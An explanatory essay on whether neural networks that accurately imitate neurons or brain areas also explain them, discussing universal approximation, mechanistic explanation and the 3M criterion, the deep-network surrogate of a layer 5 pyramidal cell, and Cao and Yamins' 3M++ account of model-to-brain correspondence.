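# Neural networks that predict a system without explaining it: accuracy, mechanism and the coarse-graining argument

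## Surrogate networks, prediction and mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers use neural networks to label images and write text. Scientists also train them to imitate other systems, such as a nerve cell, a folding protein or a second neural network, and then run the imitation to predict what the original would do. The original is the *target system*, and the imitation is a *surrogate network*.

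Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether an accurate surrogate also explains its target. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who works in psychology and computer science, argued that some neural networks do explain the visual system. They also argued that a deep network that imitates a single cortical neuron does not explain that neuron. The network predicts the cell's output very well, but on their account its parts correspond to nothing in the cell.

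### Making and scoring a surrogate

Researchers start by giving the target many different inputs $x_i$ and recording the output $y_i$ for each. For a neuron, the input might be the signals it received from other cells in the last fraction of a second, and the output might be whether it fires.

The simplest useful network has one *hidden layer*, a row of units between input and output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$, for instance the S-shaped $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which climbs from 0 to 1. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the $N$ hidden units produce:

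$$\phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) + c$$

The multipliers $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the *weights*, and $N$ is the layer's width. A "deep" network has several hidden layers, each feeding into the next. Without the curve, any stack of layers reduces to a single weighted sum, which is ordinary linear regression.

Training reduces a measure of error, usually the sum of $(\phi(x_i) - y_i)^2$ over all the pairs. The computer calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes this procedure, gradient descent, without referring to the target's internal workings. A cell's membrane and proteins affect the training only through the recorded $y_i$. The recordings contain no values for the hidden units, so training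 can give those units whatever values lower the error.

A small error on the training pairs is little evidence that a network will predict well on new inputs. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that a network with $n$ hidden units can fit any $n$ data points exactly, even if the outputs are random. Researchers therefore hold some inputs back and test the network on those. From here on, *predictive accuracy* always means accuracy on inputs not used in training. The held-back inputs usually come from the same source as the rest, though, so a high score is evidence of the surrogate's accuracy only within the range of conditions that the researchers sampled.

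For outputs that vary continuously, such as a voltage, researchers usually score a surrogate by the *share of variance explained*, which is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the variance of the target's output. If the output has a variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 1, the surrogate explains 75% of the variance. Some researchers instead report the correlation between the predictions and the output. Squaring it gives the share of variance that the predictions would explain after the best linear rescaling. A correlation of 0.7 thus corresponds to about 50% of the variance, which is roughly what Cao and Yamins report for networks that predict neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain.

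For yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a neuron fires in a given millisecond, the usual measure of accuracy is the *area under the ROC curve*. It equals the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment with a spike than to a randomly chosen moment without one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the surrogate gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two moments with spikes, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three moments without. It ranks five of the six such pairs correctly, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83.

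This score can make a surrogate look better than it is when spikes are rare. If a neuron fires in one millisecond out of a thousand, and a threshold detects 90% of the spikes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other milliseconds, the area will be around 0.95. Yet false alarms will outnumber correct detections by about eleven to one.

### A good fit is available for almost any target

The *universal approximation theorem*, from the late 1980s, helps explain how surprising it is when a surrogate scores well. It states that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere on the range. Cybenko (1989) proved one version in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik and his co-authors independently proved another.

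The reason is easy to see with one input. If a hidden unit has a very large weight, its S-curve steepens into a step, close to 0 on one side of some point and close to 1 on the other. Adding steps of different heights makes a staircase, which can follow any curve. A staircase with ten treads of equal width, each set midway between the curve's values at its two ends, imitates $f(x) = x^2$ between 0 and 1 with an error that never exceeds about 0.1. This takes only nine hidden units, one for each rise. A hundred treads bring the error under 0.01. The same staircase imitates any device that squares numbers, whether it uses gears or digital circuits.

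A neuron's output jumps between firing and not firing, so it is not continuous, and the result holds for it only in a slightly weaker form. Cybenko showed that a network with one hidden layer can also sort inputs into classes, and that the share it misclassifies can be made as small as one likes, but not zero.

Halverson singles out two practical limits of the theorem. It does not specify how many hidden units a task will need, and it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. Later work has put bounds on the number of units. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) proves that a function of $n$ inputs can be approximated to within a margin $\varepsilon$ using a number of units that grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-n}$. With one input, ten times the precision requires at most about ten times as many units. With three inputs,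 the bound allows for a thousand times as many, and with hundreds of inputs it is useless as a guide to what anyone can build.

Even so, given the theorem, a good fit alone is weak evidence about the target's parts. Hornik and colleagues concluded that a network can fail in an application for only three reasons: poor learning, too few hidden units, or inputs that do not fully determine the target's output. The target's internal makeup is not one of them. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that we would not have expected it anyway, and with a big enough network and enough data, we should expect a good fit whether or not the hidden units match anything in the target.

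When a network of modest size predicts a system well on new inputs, the relation between the system's inputs and outputs must be regular enough to recover from a limited sample. That can be a real discovery, but it is about the relation, which many different arrangements of parts could produce. For example, two teams might train a shallow, very wide network and a narrow, deep one on the same cell and get equally good scores. The hidden units of the two networks would not match each other one for one, so at most one of the networks could match the parts of the cell that way.

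### Describing a phenomenon and explaining it

Philosophers of science had terms for this gap, chiefly *mechanism*, before anyone trained a network to imitate a neuron. In *Thinking about mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) described mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. Carl Craver, James Tabery and Phyllis Illari give the looser definition now in wide use in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Under this definition, a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon, whether or not they work regularly.

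The standard example is the nerve impulse, or action potential. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −60 to −70 millivolts relative to the outside. A strong enough input opens sodium channels in the membrane, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts. Potassium channels then open, potassium ions leave, and the voltage falls back. The channels and ions are the parts, and opening and flowing are what they do. The organisation is largely a matter of timing, since the impulse gets its shape from the sodium channels opening before the potassium channels. A mechanism in this sense need not resemble a machine. Its parts also need not sit in one place, which matters for neural networks because a single function may be spread over many units.

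*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes models that explain a phenomenon from phenomenal models, which merely reproduce it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets will appear, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. A slide rule multiplies numbers using logarithmic scales, but people do not multiply that way.

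Craver's main case, a less obvious one, was the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to reproduce the nerve impulse in the giant axon of the squid. In their equations the potassium current is $G_K n^4 (V - V_K)$, where $V$ is the voltage, $V_K$ is the voltage at which there is no net potassium flow, $G_K$ is the maximum conductance, and $n$ is a quantity that changes with voltage and time. They chose $n$ and its exponent so that the curve would fit. They also warned readers against inferring a mechanism from the result, because "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. The universal approximation theorem, proved nearly forty years later, gives a general reason for the same warning.

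Levy disputes Craver's verdict on the equations in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, arguing that the model leaves out molecular detail on purpose and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined product of many small events. They disagree about how much detail an explanation needs, but neither holds that a close fit to the data is enough by itself to explain the behaviour.

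Craver concedes that a list of examples cannot settle why the difference between predicting and explaining matters when the predictions are good, so he appeals to what explanations are used for. An explanation lets people work out what would happen if something inside the system changed. For example, someone who knows the mechanism of the nerve impulse can foresee that the poison tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, will abolish it. A surrogate trained only on recordings from healthy cells has no variable for a sodium channel, so its makers would have to poison some real cells and collect new data to learn the effect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise puts *intervention* at the centre of mechanistic explanation, with researchers altering the supposed parts piece by piece and observing what each contributes.

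Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the distinction into a test, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or *3M*. It has two clauses:

- (a) The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to parts of the mechanism, or to the properties, activities or organisation of those parts.
- (b) Wherever the model makes one variable depend on another, that dependency must correspond to a causal relation among the parts.

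In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, $V$ satisfies clause (a) because it stands for the voltage across the membrane. In 1952 nobody could say what $n$ stood for. Biologists later found the channels and worked out how they open and close, and parts of the equations turned out to match them, which Craver considers luck. Clause (b) is needed because an equation has no causal direction. For example, one can solve the formula relating a pendulum's length and period for either quantity, but only the length is a cause of the other.

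Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, points out that Kaplan and Craver never quite settled how much of a model must match the mechanism. She quotes a companion paper in which Kaplan requires as little as one variable and one dependency. She also reads Kaplan and Craver as holding that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better. Craver and his co-authors reject that reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that 3M requires only some information about the mechanism.

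A surrogate network does not automatically meet even this low bar. Its inputs and outputs match the target's by construction, but a phenomenal model's match too, so meeting the bar depends on the hidden units and the weights between them. The difficulty there is how directly the parts must match, rather than how much detail the model must include. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) records the worry that 3M expects too direct a match between a model's components and the target's, which Cao and Yamins set out to fix with an extended version, 3M++.

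Mechanistic explanation is also only one of several accounts of explanation. On the minimal-model account, which Ross takes from the philosopher Robert Batterman, a model can explain why physically different systems behave alike by showing that their differences do not matter, without representing the causal details of any of them. On topological and dynamical accounts, a model explains by showing how a system's pattern of connections, or the way its states evolve, constrains what it can do. A surrogate that fails 3M might meet one of these other standards, but its accuracy alone would not be enough. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues trace much of the dispute over neural networks in neuroscience to people using different accounts without saying so. They prefer to ask how much explanatory information a given network carries, and about which phenomenon.

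On the mechanistic account, an accurate surrogate fails to explain its target if its parts do not correspond to the target's, but this failure is hard to prove. A layered network looks nothing like a cell when the two are drawn side by side, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. Every model leaves things out, and two systems that differ in detail may share an organisation once enough detail is removed. To prove that the parts do not correspond, one would have to rule out every acceptable way of removing detail, including those nobody has tried.

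## The deep network that imitates one cortical neuron

Cao and Yamins took their main case from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020). The three neuroscientists, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire, given the signals arriving at its synapses (the contacts through which other cells signal to it). To gauge how complicated a single neuron's input-output relation is, they looked at how large a network was needed to reproduce it. The journal *Neuron* published a revised version in 2021, with some different figures.

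The neuron was a computer simulation, because nobody can yet record every input to a living neuron together with its output. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* that the study therefore compares one model to another, and real neurons may be more complex. But a simulation is an advantage for studying mechanism, because its code specifies every part and every dependency between parts. Anyone who thinks a unit in the network matches something in the simulated cell can check the code.

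### The target cell

The simulated neuron is a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the six-layered cortex. Branching fibres called *dendrites* collect its inputs and carry them to the cell body, or *soma*. Short basal dendrites surround the soma. A long apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the brain, with side branches called oblique dendrites, and ends in a cluster of fine branches called the tuft.

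Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, built the cell from the reconstructed shape of a real one. Theirs is a *compartmental model*, which divides the dendritic tree into short cylinders and treats the voltage as uniform within each. The voltage $V_i$ of compartment $i$ changes according to an equation of this form:

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -\sum_k g_{k,i}\,(V_i - E_k) + \sum_j G_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i)$$

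$C_i$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first sum covers the currents through the compartment's own membrane. Each kind of channel or synapse $k$ has a conductance $g_{k,i}$, which may change with voltage and time, and a voltage $E_k$ at which its current is zero, as in Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium term. The second sum covers the current flowing in from neighbouring compartments, and $G_{ij}$ is the conductance between neighbours. The version that Beniaguev and colleagues used has 639 compartments and 12 kinds of ion channel, so running it means solving thousands of these equations together.

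Hay and colleagues took the behaviour of each kind of channel from earlier experiments. They then used a search algorithm to adjust 22 quantities, mostly channel densities, until the simulated cell reproduced 20 features of real cells' firing, such as the height and spacing of the spikes. The resulting cell produces ordinary sodium spikes, which start near the soma, and broader calcium spikes, which start in a "hot zone" between 685 and 885 micrometres up the apical dendrite, where calcium channels are much denser than elsewhere. A sodium spike also travels backwards up the dendrite. If excitation reaches the upper dendrite within a few milliseconds of the sodium spike, the two together set off a calcium spike, which makes the soma fire a further burst.

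The simulation can explain such behaviour in Craver's sense, because researchers can change a part and see what happens. When Hay and colleagues lowered the density of sodium channels in the apical dendrite from 105.5 to 82.5 picosiemens per square micrometre, sodium spikes no longer travelled properly back up the dendrite.

Beniaguev and colleagues gave this cell excitatory AMPA and NMDA receptors and inhibitory GABA-A receptors. The AMPA current fades within a few milliseconds, while the NMDA current has a decay time of 70 milliseconds. NMDA receptors also depend on the local voltage. At rest, magnesium ions block most of their channels, and a rising voltage drives the ions out. Near the resting voltage, a rise of 10 millivolts slightly more than doubles the NMDA conductance in this simulation. The added current raises the voltage further, which can build into a local spike in the dendrite.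 The effect of one NMDA synapse therefore depends on activity at nearby synapses.

These NMDA receptors are also the part of the target model least constrained by recordings. Hay and colleagues left NMDA spikes out of their fit because too little was known about the number and location of the receptors. Beniaguev and colleagues used a standard model of the receptor and distributed the synapses evenly over the dendritic tree.

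### One hidden unit for the simplest neuron

Before turning to the full cell, the researchers tried their method on the *integrate-and-fire* neuron, a textbook model with no dendrites at all. Between spikes its voltage, measured from rest, is a sum of fading traces of past inputs:

$$V(t) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{t_i \le t} e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}$$

Here $t_i$ runs over the times at which input $i$ delivered a spike, and $w_i$ is the jump in voltage that each spike causes. The jump is +5 millivolts for the 80 excitatory inputs and −5 millivolts for the 20 inhibitory ones. The *membrane time constant* $\tau$, here 20 milliseconds, determines how fast the effect of a spike fades. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

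A network with a single hidden unit learned to predict this neuron after training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity. It received the last 80 milliseconds of all 100 inputs, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.997. Training gave the excitatory inputs positive weights and the inhibitory inputs negative weights, although nobody had labelled which were which. The weights were exponentially smaller for inputs further back in time, and the researchers could recover $\tau$ from the rate of decay.

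In this case, the weighted sum in the surrogate's hidden unit corresponds to the target neuron's voltage, and the unit's weights correspond to the size and decay of each input's effect. The match comes easily because the target is little more than a weighted sum followed by a threshold. It is incomplete, though, because the network receives no record of the neuron's past spikes and has nothing that represents the reset. This probably reduces the network's accuracy only slightly, since the neuron fires only about twice a second.

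### Seven layers for the full cell

For the layer 5 cell, the researchers placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every compartment, for a total of 1,278 input channels. They drove these with random spikes at varying rates, up to a total equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The cell fired about once a second. The networks had to predict both the spikes and the voltage at the soma, and the researchers scored them on simulations not used in training.

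A long search through fully connected networks, both wide and deep, found none that fitted well. What worked was a *temporal convolutional network*. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum over a stretch of recent time, and repeats it at every millisecond with the same weights. The output of unit $c$ in layer $l$ is

$$h^{(l)}_c(t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c'} \sum_{s=0}^{k_l - 1} w^{(l)}_{c,c',s}\, h^{(l-1)}_{c'}(t-s) + b^{(l)}_c\Big)$$

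where $h^{(0)}$ stands for the input spikes, $k_l$ is the number of milliseconds that layer $l$ covers, and $c'$ runs over all the units of the layer below. The values that one unit produces over time form a *channel*. A unit in the second layer combines the recent past of every first-layer channel, and each of those values already depends on a stretch of input, so the window widens from layer to layer. Three layers covering 5, 3 and 3 milliseconds together reach back over $1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9$ milliseconds of input. In the fully connected networks, as the researchers set them up, only the first layer looked back in time, and the later layers combined its current values.

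The successful network had seven layers of 128 channels each. The area under its ROC curve was 0.991, and it explained 94.6% of the variance in the soma's voltage below the firing threshold, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. It ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023), which used the same data, reports that the network needed about 10 million weights. The first layer uses 1,278 × 128 weights, or about 164,000, for each millisecond it covers.

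Because spikes are rare, a network with an area of 0.991 can still raise many false alarms. To turn the network's scores into a spike train, the researchers chose a threshold that gives false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. That makes about two false alarms a second, compared with about one real spike a second. Many of these false alarms may be real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as both a false alarm and a miss. For this reason, the researchers also used cross-correlation to compare the timing of the predicted and real spike trains.

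### The seven layers and the cell's own stages

A single input spike takes very different routes through the cell and the network. In the cell, a spike that reaches a synapse in the apical tuft opens receptors there, and current enters one compartment. The local voltage rises, which may unblock nearby NMDA receptors. Some of the current spreads into neighbouring compartments, weakening as it goes, and joins current from other branches where the dendrites meet. If enough current reaches the hot zone at the right moment, it triggers a calcium spike. The remaining current travels down the trunk to the soma, and if the soma fires, a sodium spike travels back up the same path. All 639 compartments are active at once, and neighbouring compartments affect each other.

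In the network, the same input spike goes straight to all 128 units of the first layer, along with every other recent spike from anywhere on the dendritic tree. A first-layer unit can therefore combine inputs from distant branches directly. Each layer feeds the next, with no feedback. The network carries nothing from one moment to the next except a record of its inputs. The cell keeps no such record, and past inputs affect its future only through the voltages, channel states and calcium levels they have left behind.

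The mismatch in the number of stages is fairly weak evidence of a difference between the cell and the network. A signal from the hot zone crosses more than thirty compartments on its way to the soma, but halving the length of each compartment would double that number without changing the cell. The time spans of the network's layers are also a matter of choice. Beniaguev and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on how they divided a fixed total window among the layers, so they gave the first layer the longest share, mainly to make its weights easier to display. The wiring is stronger evidence, because the cell has local, two-way connections and a state that persists, and the network has none of these.

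A network's units can be made to follow a neuron's anatomy more closely. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal cell as a two-layer network, which Spieler and colleagues describe as an analogy to the dendritic tree. Beniaguev and colleagues did not constrain their network in this way, so training could give any first-layer unit any mixture of inputs, whichever branches they came from.

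### Removing the NMDA receptors

The researchers suspected that the cell needed such a deep network because of its NMDA receptors. They removed the NMDA conductance, left the AMPA and GABA-A synapses in place, and trained new networks on the altered cell. A single hidden layer of 128 units now gave an area of 0.991 and explained 95.0% of the variance in voltage, as good a fit as seven layers had given for the full cell.

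As a control, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on the cell with its NMDA receptors intact. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.977, meaning it ranked 2.3% of the pairs of moments with and without a spike in the wrong order, compared with 0.9% for the seven-layer network. The comparison between the cell with and without NMDA current is imperfect because the two versions received different inputs. Without NMDA current the cell would have fired less, so the researchers raised the input rates to keep it at about one spike a second. Still, the change in the network is large, and it fits what physiologists already knew about how NMDA receptors make neighbouring synapses interact.

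The experiment also shows that the size of the network depends only loosely on the makeup of the cell it imitates. Removing the NMDA receptors takes away one kind of conductance but leaves the cell's 639 compartments, its dozen kinds of channel and both of its spiking zones. Yet the network that imitates the cell shrinks from seven layers to one. If the layers stood for stages of processing in the cell, removing the receptors would have to eliminate six stages, even though all the dendrites that carry the current remain.

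Removing another part, a potassium channel at the soma that opens when calcium builds up, improved the predictions further. The researchers do not explain this, but the channel's dependence on calcium may be the reason. In the cell that Hay and colleagues published, calcium at the soma has a decay time of 460 milliseconds. One of the larger networks for the cell without NMDA received only 120 milliseconds of input, so calcium left over from earlier spikes could affect the cell's firing in ways the network could not detect.

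The researchers made all of these removals in the simulated cell rather than in a trained network, because the seven-layer network has no variable for the NMDA conductance that they could set to zero. To find out what the receptors contribute, they had to change the cell, generate new data and train again, as in the tetrodotoxin example.

### What the first-layer weights reveal

The weights of a first-layer unit form a map, or *filter*, with location on the dendritic tree along one axis and time before the present along the other. The filter shows which patterns of input raise the unit's output and which lower it. For the full cell, Beniaguev and colleagues display the filters of three of the 128 units. One unit sums recent input to the basal and oblique dendrites and gives almost no weight to the apical tuft. Another responds mainly to the tuft, and its output rises when the tuft has received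 excitation but no inhibition over the last 40 milliseconds. The researchers report that the other units vary widely, and that some respond most strongly when inputs arrive in a particular order along a dendrite. Filters for the tuft tend to cover a longer time than filters for synapses near the soma, so the researchers infer that exact timing matters less in the tuft.

In the cell without NMDA receptors, all the filters gave the tuft a weight of almost zero. This suggests that the tuft needs NMDA receptors to have much influence on when the soma fires. But calcium spikes still occurred occasionally in that cell's apical dendrite. The surrogate contained almost no trace of this part of the mechanism, because training rewards a network only for what helps to predict the output.

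The clearest filters came from modelling a much smaller target, one dendritic branch of a different cell, a pyramidal neuron from layers 2 and 3 of a mouse's visual cortex. The branch had nine excitatory synapses with NMDA receptors, and a network with four hidden units was enough to predict the voltage they produced at the soma. One unit summed very recent input close to the soma, and another summed recent input near the tip. The third responded most strongly to sequences running from the tip towards the soma. This makes physical sense because signals from the tip take longer to reach the soma, so they arrive together with signals that start later and closer. The fourth unit combined prolonged input at the tip with precisely timed input near the soma.

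The researchers had trained the network on random spikes, and they used this branch to test it on regular sequences that almost never occur in random input. They activated each of the nine synapses exactly once, 5 milliseconds apart, in many different orders. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.86 for an index of direction that earlier researchers had proposed for the same branch. Squared, these correlations correspond to 98% and 74% of the variance. This is good evidence that the network learned something general about how the branch combines its inputs. The branch's shape, synapses and channels were the same as in training, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they changed.

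The four readable filters also don't correspond to four separate parts of the neuron. The simulated branch consists of segments that pass current to one another, and only the branch as a whole responds more strongly to one order of inputs than another. The same segments also produce the effects that the network assigns to its other three units. In the full network, the filters are even further from a description of the parts, because they cover only the first of seven layers. Beniaguev and colleagues say only that the other six mix and match what the first provides. ELSC, the authors' own institute, wrote in its *Paper of the month* (2021) that the network gives a "substantially more transparent view of the function of the neuron". The filters support that if "function" means the way a neuron turns inputs into spikes, but they reveal much less about how the dendrites do this.

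### The published version

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, published in *Neuron* in 2021, reports that the layer 5 cell needed a temporal convolutional network of five to eight layers, where the preprint had given seven. As in the preprint, one hidden layer was enough once the NMDA receptors were removed. The paper also reports that the network for the full cell did well on inputs far outside its training range, whereas the preprint's test of this kind was on the single branch. It now describes a dendritic branch as matching its input against a set of templates in space and time.

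Reports of the network's total size vary slightly. Quanta Magazine reported layers of up to 256 units and a total of about 1,000 in most of the networks, while ELSC's *In the Spotlight* gives a total of 600 to 900. The preprint's seven layers of 128 units make 896. Quanta's "99% accuracy" is probably the preprint's area of 0.991, which Spieler and colleagues describe as the preprint's own threshold for a good enough fit.

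The researchers call these sizes an upper limit because they had tried only two families of network, and a smaller one might exist that their training failed to find. Later researchers did find much smaller ones. London told Quanta Magazine that most of the many designs they tried had failed, and that he was not sure five to eight layers was the final number. He also thought that a single layer might be enough if it were exponentially wider, as Cybenko's theorem would suggest, though it would probably take far more data and time to train. The cell has the same dendrites and channels whether the network that imitates it has five layers or eight, so we cannot tell from the number of layers alone how many stages of processing the cell has.

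## What it takes for a model's parts to correspond

To test whether a network's parts match a brain's, researchers need to know how much detail a description may leave out and how freely they may translate between the two sets of parts. Cao and Yamins offer a rule for each in 3M++, their extension of Kaplan and Craver's 3M. They call the rule about detail *predictively adequate runnable abstraction* and the rule about translation *transform similarity*.

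### How much detail a model may drop

Cao and Yamins argue that the importance of differences between an artificial network and a brain depends on what one wants to explain. Sceptics find it obvious that such a network cannot map onto a brain, because its units do not fire spikes or divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, and most researchers doubt that brains learn by gradient descent. Nobody expects a network to respond to a drug, or a graphics chip to react to a lack of oxygen, as a brain does. But these differences may not matter if the question is how an animal recognises an object at a glance. Cao and Yamins recommend the least detailed description that includes whatever the ability depends on and still predicts what the target does.

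Researchers check that a description has kept enough detail by running it. A *runnable* model takes new inputs of the kind the real system receives and produces the behaviour of interest. The inputs must be new because a table of every recorded image and the animal's response would reproduce the existing data perfectly but could not predict the response to a new image. A model that can predict responses to new images must have captured something about how the real system produces them.

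Cao and Yamins's main example is the *ventral visual pathway*, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. It goes from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Researchers who study how areas connect often draw each area as a single box. Such a diagram is useful, but it cannot be run as a model, because a single box per area cannot represent the differences between a picture of a dog and a picture of a car. To get from pixels to a category, the model needs many units in each area, each able to take different values.

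A model also fails to run if it starts from information the animal has to work out. Some researchers have tried to predict the activity of IT neurons with "ideal observers", which are given each image's category or other attributes. These models do the task perfectly but cannot take pixels as input, and they predict IT neurons substantially less well than networks that compute the category from the image.

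How much detail a model needs also depends on how finely researchers specify the behaviour. A description that reproduces an animal's average accuracy may be too coarse to predict which images the animal gets wrong. Predicting well on new inputs is not enough to show that a model's parts match the target's, since the seven-layer network that imitates the layer 5 cell does this even though its parts do not match the cell's.

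### Why other animals set the standard

Matching a model to the monkey brain is difficult because every monkey's brain is different, and each one changes over time. For example, place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and they regularly switch to different spots. Neuroscientists therefore already need some way to translate between individuals. Cao and Yamins propose using the same kind of translation for models. Researchers would first find which functions they need to predict a brain area in one animal from the same area in another, and would then allow only those functions when mapping a model onto an animal. This set of permitted functions is the *transform class*.

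For higher visual areas such as V4 and IT, neuroscientists often use linear functions. Let $n_i^T(x)$ be the response of neuron $i$ in a target animal $T$ to an image $x$. The two animals match if fixed weights $a_{ji}$ exist such that, for every image,

$$n_i^T(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ji}\, n_j^S(x)$$

where $j$ runs over the $M$ neurons in the same area of a source animal $S$. To test a model, researchers replace the source animal's neurons with the units in one layer of the network.

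A stricter rule would pair each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other animal. Suppose one animal has two neurons with responses $u$ and $v$, and another has two with responses $u+v$ and $u+2v$. No neuron in one animal matches a neuron in the other, but the two pairs carry the same information because each can be computed from the other using weighted sums. Subtracting $u+v$ from $u+2v$ gives $v$, and subtracting $u+2v$ from twice $u+v$ gives $u$. One-to-one matching may work in the retina, where the circuits vary little between individuals. In IT, where neurons depend heavily on experience, Cao and Yamins think it is almost certainly too strict, since it would imply that two healthy monkeys have different visual systems.

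If any function were allowed, a photograph would count as a match for IT. IT gets most of its information from V4, which gets its information from the image, so an unrestricted function could compute IT's responses from V4 or even from the pixels. Requiring the function to be linear prevents this because the brain's processing between the areas is not linear. For instance, a response that depends on the product $uv$ is not a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$. Recordings are consistent with this, since V4 in one monkey is much closer to V4 in another, up to a linear function, than it is to IT in the same monkey. Cao and Yamins add that an invertible linear function doesn't change what a weighted readout can extract from an area, so two areas that match in this sense would support the same performance on any task read out that way.

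Cao and Yamins treat the linear class as provisional. It is probably too loose for V1, since every monkey's V1 has neurons that detect edges, but a linear mixture of edge detectors need not contain any edge detectors. It is also somewhat too loose for IT, where many neurons prefer faces, because a linear function can change how many units have that preference. When they wrote, nobody had recorded enough neurons from enough animals to determine the right class.

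A weighted blend of many artificial units may not seem like a part of anything, and Colaço and colleagues call it far from obvious how such a mapping works. Cao and Yamins defend the mapping on the grounds that neuroscientists need the same formula to say which neurons correspond in two monkeys, so real brains would fail a stricter standard.

### Two systems at one level of description

Cao and Yamins draw their scheme as a diagram, with several brains, made of cells, on one side and a network running on a chip on the other. An arrow from the brains discards ion channels and keeps firing rates, while an arrow from the chip discards transistors and keeps the activity of the network's units. The arrows can't be reversed, since firing rates do not determine the channels that produced them. Both arrows lead to the same level of description, where every system consists of units with varying activity,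 arranged in stages. At that level, functions from the transform class link the brains to one another and the network to each brain, in both directions.

The model must also change from one stage to the next as the brain does. Suppose that one layer of a network corresponds to V4 and a later layer to IT. Researchers could take the activity $u$ in the earlier layer, run the network forward to the later layer and translate the result into IT responses. Alternatively, they could translate $u$ into V4 responses first and let the brain's own processing carry those forward to IT. If the model is right, both routes give the same answer:

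$$A_{\text{IT}}\big(f(u)\big) \approx g\big(A_{\text{V4}}(u)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network's processing between the two layers, $g$ is the brain's processing between the two areas, and $A_{\text{V4}}$ and $A_{\text{IT}}$ are the translations. Mathematicians say that such a diagram *commutes*. A surrogate can match its target's inputs and outputs without satisfying this equation at any stage in between.

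Cao and Yamins use this scheme to rule out a huge shallow network. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can imitate a deep network arbitrarily closely, so it could be runnable and accurate. But it may need exponentially more units than the deep network, and it merges all the brain's areas into one layer. The function linking it to a deep network would therefore be nothing like the function linking two monkeys' brains.

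The exclusion depends on testing the translation in both directions. A linear function can translate from the shallow network to the brain, because the same theorem covers the response of an IT neuron. One sufficiently wide layer could even reproduce V1, V4 and IT together. Translating from the brain to the network is much harder. If the layer has a million units and the brain area has a thousand neurons, weighted sums of the neurons' responses can produce at most a thousand independent patterns, far too few to reproduce a million units that vary independently. The one-way linear fit that researchers have usually run is therefore a weaker test than the diagram requires.

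### The models that Cao and Yamins accept

Cao and Yamins accept the Hodgkin–Huxley equations as a mechanistic model, provided the variables stand for subunits of the ion channels. They accept the compartmental model of the layer 5 cell for the same reason.

Their next example is a model of V1 built from *Gabor filters*. Each filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards the edges:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)\big)$$

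The number $f$ sets how closely packed the stripes are, and $\theta$ sets their orientation. The model multiplies the filter by each patch of an image, point by point, and adds up the results. The total is large where the image contains stripes or edges of the right width and orientation. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that many V1 neurons respond best to edges at particular orientations. The model runs on any image, and each of its units can probably stand for a single neuron, at least among the V1 neurons it predicts well. Researchers now know it is too simple for V1 as a whole.

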